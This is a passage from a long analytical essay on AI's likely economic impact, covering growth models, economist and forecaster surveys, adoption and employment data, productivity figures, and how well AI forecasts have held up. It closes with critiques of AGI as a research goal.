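The formula also omits gains from new products and faster research, because it counts only savings on work people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Acemoglu's choice of the channels through which AI can raise productivity. The formula also describes a one-off gain, which ends once firms have automated everything worth automating. Aghion and Bunel thought growth would probably fall back afterwards unless AI also took over the production of ideas.

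### Explosive growth and its weakest links

Some economists think AI could take over the production of ideas, and that growth would then be far faster than any in history. If a country today doubles its machines but keeps the same workforce, output rises by only about a quarter, under the usual assumption that capital accounts for a third of production. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI can do all the work, adding machines also adds workers. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the country can invest the extra output in still more machines.

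Automated research makes growth accelerate, because each generation of machines is also better than the last. If the economy took 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, it would become infinitely large after 40 years. In practice, energy, land or something else would run out first, but a great deal could change before then.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises this literature. Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They listed regulation, physical limits and misaligned AI as possible obstacles.

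The usual reply is that production is only as fast as its slowest task. If producing anything requires many tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy. Automating half of all tasks can then at most double output, however well AI does them. At 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold.

Assuming fixed proportions overstates the limit, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Even under that assumption, the economy can grow enormously if automation gets close enough to completion, with most of the growth coming at the end. Going from no automation to 50% adds as much as the whole present economy, while going from 90% to 99% adds 90 times as much. The weakest-link argument is therefore a strong reason to expect growth to start slowly, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay slow forever. Robots still do much physical work badly, so the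 slow period could last a long time.

### What economists expect

Few economists expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted for the medium run. Economists cited slow adoption, possible shortages of infrastructure, unfavourable demographics and the history of earlier technologies as reasons not to expect a sharper change.

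Karger and colleagues also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and would finish years of research in months or days. Economists still predicted annual growth of only 3.5%. Over 25 years, that would make the economy about 27% larger than growth of 2.5% would. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

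Bullish forecasters would find 3.5% absurdly low for a world like that. Earlier technologies are a weak guide to it because none of them could do most of what people do. The economists were much less sure about this scenario than about their main forecast, and the survey closed before METR's November assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results.

The researchers also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. If that is right, the two sides could agree on every forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario up to the automated research staff and still expect quite different things in the decades afterwards.

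Later surveys have not shown a rapid shift towards the bullish view. In October 2026, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅, the *Financial Times* reported that 54% of 94 economists expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) shows that at the end of November, macroeconomists expected continued growth and no recession soon. They thought the most likely cause of the next recession would be a collapse in AI spending.

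### Wide adoption, shallow use

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom the survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys from late 2025. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau, but about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption by firms had grown by 68% in the year to September, and AI took far less time than electricity to reach as many workplaces.

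But people who use AI may not use it much. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, also found wide but shallow adoption among American firms. Executives there reported larger gains than the researchers could measure. METR found the same bias in programmers who thought AI had made them faster.

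Firms' shallow use of AI is consistent with a transformation that takes decades, but the speed at which they are adopting it could mean a faster one. Firms can buy AI much sooner than they could once rewire a factory, so the speed of the transformation depends on how long they then take to reorganize their work.

AI companies' sales are growing very quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say these companies now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. They also document a surge in spending on data centres and the chips inside them. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser. This spending counts towards GDP as soon as someone builds a data centre, whether or not its customers become more productive. Fast growth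 during the building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI is already affecting jobs comes from payroll records. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared workers of the same age in higher- and lower-ranked occupations.

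Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would now stand at 110% of its old level and not 89%:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap had been 15% a year earlier by the same measure. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

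Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of these occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each job requires and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues describe found a similar fall in young people's employment, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted AI.

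Evidence from two other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other factors contributed.

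Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with a gap that widens by four points in a year, though the idea that AI will have no visible effect for decades is hard to reconcile with such a gap. Companies can stop hiring juniors without reorganising anything, so this kind of change should come early even if other changes are slow. If experienced workers in the same jobs began to fall behind too, that would be much better evidence for a transformation within years.

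### Productivity statistics

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest rate since 2020.

A revision that large a month later is a reason not to conclude much from one quarter. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

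Economists disagree about how much of the improvement in productivity comes from AI. Carollo and colleagues think AI has contributed little so far, and that the improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. The timing supports their view, since the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw no effect in the national figures at first, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

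The formula allows a rough check of whether AI explains the pickup since 2019, which is about 0.8 percentage points a year. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 0.5 points a year. To explain the whole pickup, AI's effect would already have to be larger than in that scenario, which is hard to believe when nine in ten executives have noticed no effect. AI could still explain a small and growing part of the pickup.

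### Vulnerabilities, theorems and algorithms

If AI can do research, the world should be making discoveries faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change around the start of 2026 in every public data series its researchers could find.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. Microsoft was publishing flaws at about 2.5 times the previous year's rate, though it credited AI for few of them.

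In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to exploit was only 10% higher. Many of the newly found flaws are minor, and attackers often take months or years to use a flaw. So even in a purely digital field, where AI can search at any hour and check its own results, a sharp rise in discoveries has not yet led to a similar rise in consequences.

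METR's researchers thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated but found the change hard to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. By then, AI had solved only three problems from the older lists of famous open questions. Results that autumn on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, along with OpenAI's hundreds of other results, removed most of the doubt about the acceleration.

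The rate at which algorithms improve showed no clear change. The researchers followed seven measures of how efficiently software does a fixed job, including training a small language model, compressing Wikipedia and playing chess. AI had contributed to records in two. It cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, not an unusually large gain by past standards, and its five contributions to training the language model accounted for a fairly small share of the progress there. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 Elo points a year.

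This is a problem for the bullish forecasts, because a loop of self-improvement has to produce better algorithms. It also seems to conflict with METR's own later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. METR suggests that AI companies may keep their best methods secret, that people may have spent far more money searching for vulnerabilities, or that some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models. Secrecy is quite plausible for AI research, though not for chess. The evidence is therefore consistent with a fast loop inside a few companies, but there is little sign that it has spread to algorithms in general.

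### Why cures take longer

Leaders of AI companies have made some of their largest promises about medicine. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports on scientists who doubt that AI will cure cancer soon. It opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in healthcare and greatly admires Hassabis.

Clinical trials would cause much of the delay, as Narayanan points out. If trials and approval took nine years, a drug that an automated laboratory designed in a day in 2027 would reach patients in 2036.

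No computer can check whether a drug cures a disease the way Lean checks a proof. A molecule can attach to its target as intended and still fail because the target turns out not to matter much in sick people. Cells in a dish and laboratory mice don't reliably show whether a target matters, so researchers learn this mostly from clinical trials.

Even if AI picked better drug candidates and more of them succeeded, the drugs would arrive no sooner, because they would still have to go through clinical trials. Forecasters who expect AI to deliver drugs faster have to argue that it will also replace most of those trials, perhaps by simulating the human body well enough to convince regulators. Nobody has come close to doing that.

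### How long a delay would be normal

The spread of electricity offers a possible timetable if AI takes decades to change the economy. Rinehart (2026), drawing on the historian Paul David, told a Senate committee that American factories began to adopt electricity in the 1890s, that it overtook steam around 1920, and that the transition was complete only in the 1940s. On the same schedule, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI would become the normal way of working around 2050 and the transition would end in the 2070s. National statistics should then show almost no effect from AI four years after that release.

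People who expect a transformation within years also have no reason to expect large effects yet, because they think those begin when AI can do whole jobs. Until then, the weakest-link arithmetic implies small gains. But their view rules out a long delay once AI can do whole jobs. If AI replaces a research staff in 2027 and can do most office work soon after, productivity should be growing at several times its usual rate by the early 2030s. Ten more years of growth at 2.5% would be strong evidence against their view, unless AI had stopped improving.

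Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) puts growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario at more than seven times its current pace. If the current pace is a little over 2% a year, that means about 15%. Someone has made a bet on whether American GDP per person will grow about that fast, rising at least 15% in one year from its previous peak, before the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and a remade economy within a year or two after that should be eager to bet on such a rise at those odds.

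## How forecasters have performed, and how their methods shape the answer

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 into the next century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from forecasters' methods. Researchers answering a survey, trained forecasters in a tournament, visitors to a prediction website, and people who build simulations or write scenarios all arrive at their dates differently and tend to make different mistakes.

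### Surveys of researchers

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The date people quote is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

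That year was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

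Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. Before answering, people who got the question about occupations estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have had physical work in mind, or added the time employers would take to adopt the machines, though they were told to ignore adoption.

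Forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the milestone is the same. One group estimated when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and put it 17 years away. Another group estimated the chance for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers, and nobody knows which group is more accurate.

The result also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. If three people give chances of 90%, 5% and 5% for an event by 2040, the mean is 33% and the median is 5%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, took the median, and got 2073 from the same survey. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. His figures for the spread of opinion are more useful. A quarter of respondents gave full automation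 by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Forecasting Transformative AI* surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, and those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the other two.

Researchers have made large forecasting errors despite their expertise. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, AI had produced a computer-checked proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and had helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was no more accurate, with a median forecast of about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

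Their forecasts also change a lot in response to recent events. The predicted date for machines doing every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In that same year, the predicted dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

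People often cite the AAAI's 2025 survey alongside these dates, but its best-known result is that 76% of respondents doubted scaling would produce AGI. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, whether companies could reach it by adding new methods to the present ones, or whether AI could transform the economy without being AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 after one more good idea, as Chollet roughly does, could be among the 76%.

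### Panels and prediction platforms

Newer surveys question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gathers monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

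The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The 2050 date also comes with a condition. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. Half of the remaining probability falls by 2050 and three quarters by 2065, so the unconditional chances are roughly:

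by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

The date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of existing is therefore later than 2050, probably in the second half of the 2050s. They were also forecasting one another's opinions. Since people disagree about whether Astra is AGI, most of the panel might not accept that AGI exists until years after a system meets the definition.

The institute itself has misinterpreted answers to questions of this type. It once asked forecasters what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, and reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" might be almost certain that the majority will choose something else. The institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*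 after readers pointed this out.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines date ranges that anyone can submit. One question is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A copy of the page in the Longterm Wiki from 26 February 2026 shows a combined forecast of April 2033, with about 1,800 forecasters. Another copy there, stored by April, shows August 2032.

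The site's forecasts have moved much further than that. A second question concerns a weaker form of AGI, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast date fell from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later. A single system has to do everything on the question's checklist, which includes solving university entrance mathematics from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A checklist makes a question easier to settle, but one odd item can delay the answer for years. For example, AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on an old video game.

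The dates that these methods produce refer to different events:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
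| Metaculus | by April 2026 | Announcement of the first general AI system | August 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace a leading company's research staff, if nobody slows it down | 2027 |

Only the last row takes account of METR's November assessment of Anthropic. It also has the narrowest milestone.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the dates in the table are too far off to check, so the best evidence on forecasters' skill comes from shorter-range questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

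The most famous question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

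superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% gets 0.25. Both groups did terribly.

But one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events and is right about the odds. About one of those events should happen, and the forecaster would score 0.95 on it and almost zero on the other 42, for an excellent average of 0.02. People also remember the Olympiad question because the result was so surprising, and choosing questions that way could make any good forecaster look bad.

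AI also beat expectations on three of the tournament's other questions, which concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Bad luck is therefore a less likely explanation for the forecasters' errors.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
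| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, underestimating language models, than four separate ones. The superforecasters underestimated them more. If the results had been independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

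Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected clean hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did, but the superforecasters were closer because they were more cautious. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

Forecasters can also correct themselves as evidence comes in. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened two years after the tournament, and its 21 forecasters settled on December 2025.

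### Choosing the right trend

Extending a trend still requires deciding which trend to extend. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. In January 2026, before the METR work that later made her so bullish, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model then available, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours and had come out in November. Over the 13 months to the end of 2026, the doubling time makes a large difference:

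doubling every 7 months: 5 hours × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours

doubling every 3.6 months: 5 hours × 2^(13/3.6) ≈ 61 hours

Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast 24 hours, a little above the slower trend, with an 80% chance that the figure would be under about 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model could do 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her month-old forecast already felt much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. Her January forecast was almost certainly too low, but METR's tasks soon became too easy to show whether the new one was right.

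Todd made the same mistake in 2025. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's members also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

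One-off breakthroughs are even harder to forecast because there is no trend to extend. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In 2025, LEAP's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one by 2040, with a quarter of them giving about 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

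Todd's scoring puts superforecasters and the public furthest behind, followed by AI experts. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad medal came true on time. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would be writing 90% of code.

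Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, and a prediction that came true late is counted as a miss in the ledger. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so Amodei's prediction looks premature at his own company, though it is still far from true for programmers worldwide. A one-year delay matters far more for a forecast that AI will take over research in 2027 than for a forecast about 2050.

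### Grading models and scenarios

An explicit model such as the AI Futures Model makes its assumptions visible, but a mistake in its structure affects every date it produces, so forecasters adjust the output by judgement. In 2025, Eli Lifland's model gave December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, though such errors can make a forecast too late as easily as too early. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he said he was glad he had done so and would move his forecasts later again, though by less. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected AI to replace whole research staffs in 2027.

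Forecasters can also derive dates by writing a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded the finished draft and started again. They also drew on trends, war games and experts' comments. A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but readers can check each detail.

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well, and contrasts it with the superforecasters' 2.3%. This is evidence of skill, because few people at the time were willing to be so specific. But it is one scenario, and people talk about it because it did well, so a fair test would also include the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

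*AI 2027* is a better test because it was published before anyone knew the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, grade it by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario has a leading AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, so on that measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

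Kokotajlo uses these grades to make a new forecast. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months in should take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. Counting from April 2025, that means mid-2027 and early 2028, the dates he suggested in August for an Automated Coder.

The grades are less solid than they look because the authors mark their own work and the result depends on which predictions they include. Between February and August, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the scenario's clearest failures. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Dropping these predictions may explain some of the improvement in the grades, though newer data also helped.

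Another grade, for progress on coding time horizons, depended on which curve was used for comparison, because the authors had drawn the published one incorrectly. Progress was 66% as fast as that curve showed, but 104% as fast as their model implied. In August they judged that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, but in November, after METR's assessment, they put it five months ahead.

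### Capabilities and social effects

The contest in which Cotra came third allows a direct comparison between forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of its effects. Its entrants were a fairly bullish group, half of whom expected machines that could do every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
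|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

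The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench. They expected half the revenue the companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern.

*AI 2027* shows much the same pattern. Its authors call their forecast of public attention their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose a bad measure, since AI seems more prominent to them than the survey suggests. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and urgently acquiring chips in mid-2026. The authors haven't heard of this happening and think they would have if it had. They were nearly right about China's technology. They predicted that its best models would be about six months behind the American ones, and the gap is about seven.

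So the bullish forecasters have been better at predicting what AI can do than how the public and governments will respond. This partly supports the middle view, which expects institutions to move slowly. Patel says models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict.

Revenue, however, has grown faster than forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. People have adopted AI faster than even many enthusiasts expected.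 Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that adoption is only the first step, and the evidence supports them there, since AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment. But most forecasters, including Todd, had not expected such an effect by now, so its absence doesn't show that the bullish group was wrong.

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores accurately are not necessarily right about the longer term. In the 2025 contest, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil could predict identical scores for next year's models and still disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be transformative, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing real jobs than Lifland does. In the 2022 tournament, researchers likewise found no link between how accurate people were on short-term questions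 and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

AI may eventually make better forecasts than any of these groups. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. This casts some doubt on the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not expect AI to forecast meaningfully better than trained people. But researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to unusual questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred first, and questions about the arrival of AGI are very unusual.

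The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

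## Whether talk of AGI distorts research and policy

Forecasts of AGI influence researchers, investors and governments long before anyone can check them, and critics think most of that influence is harmful. They say talk of AGI misdirects research, attracts money on false grounds, distracts from the harm AI already does, and misleads governments. These are claims about cause and effect, so showing that AGI is badly defined or far off doesn't prove them. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 could still agree that companies exploit the idea.

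### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the most detailed case about research. They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that AGI talk makes each one worse:

- *Illusion of consensus.* People who use the same word assume that they share a goal. News reports, for instance, often repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition the speaker has in mind.
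- *Supercharging bad science.* Vague concepts make claims hard to refute. One group of researchers took a model's ability to connect objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this resembles human imagination.
- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of "universal intelligence" that leaves out the question of which abilities are worth having.
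- *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal with little merit of its own. Researchers gain prestige and money by topping benchmarks, even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.
- *Generality debt.* Developers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can't test a system under normal operating conditions if its makers say it works in any environment.
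- *Normalized exclusion.* Experts in other fields and the people a system will affect have no say in its goals. In 2015, image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years later.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose those goals. They also want computing power spread more evenly among different approaches.

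They answer the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. Their main example of that view is Google DeepMind's scheme of levels, which separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They concede that careful work of this kind may avoid some of the traps, but they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that a careful definition can control how people use the word. Because "intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost anything, they expect people to keep attaching their hopes and fears to AGI when they ask for money and power.

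The paper supports its argument with examples and other scholars' work, but it doesn't measure whether researchers who aim for AGI fall into these traps more often than others. Some of the examples have little to do with AGI. The software that mislabelled people was an ordinary image classifier, and researchers would chase benchmark scores under any goal with a leaderboard. The illusion of consensus is the best supported of the six traps. When OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the "AGI era" in September 2026, much of the argument that followed was about what the term meant.

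### Whether language models crowded out other ideas

François Chollet thinks AGI is a good goal, but that excitement about language models has made it harder to reach. In June 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years, for two reasons. Other companies had followed OpenAI in no longer publishing their best methods, and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by attracting people and money that might have gone to other approaches. He said that progress was faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

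Some evidence supports the point about secrecy. Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with Chollet, noted on the same podcast that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no technical details, even though the design behind all such models came from open research. Sloman (2026) gives a later example in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. However, companies would have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such methods secret even if nobody talked about AGI.

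*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measures how far AI research has concentrated on language models by tracking the topics of papers at five leading conferences. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. The five conferences together had about 1,296 such papers in 2025, more than on any other topic in any year.

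Part of this enormous shift may be a change of tools. Someone who studies translation with a language model may still be studying translation. Researchers also have good reason to adopt a method that works, whether or not they believe it leads to AGI.

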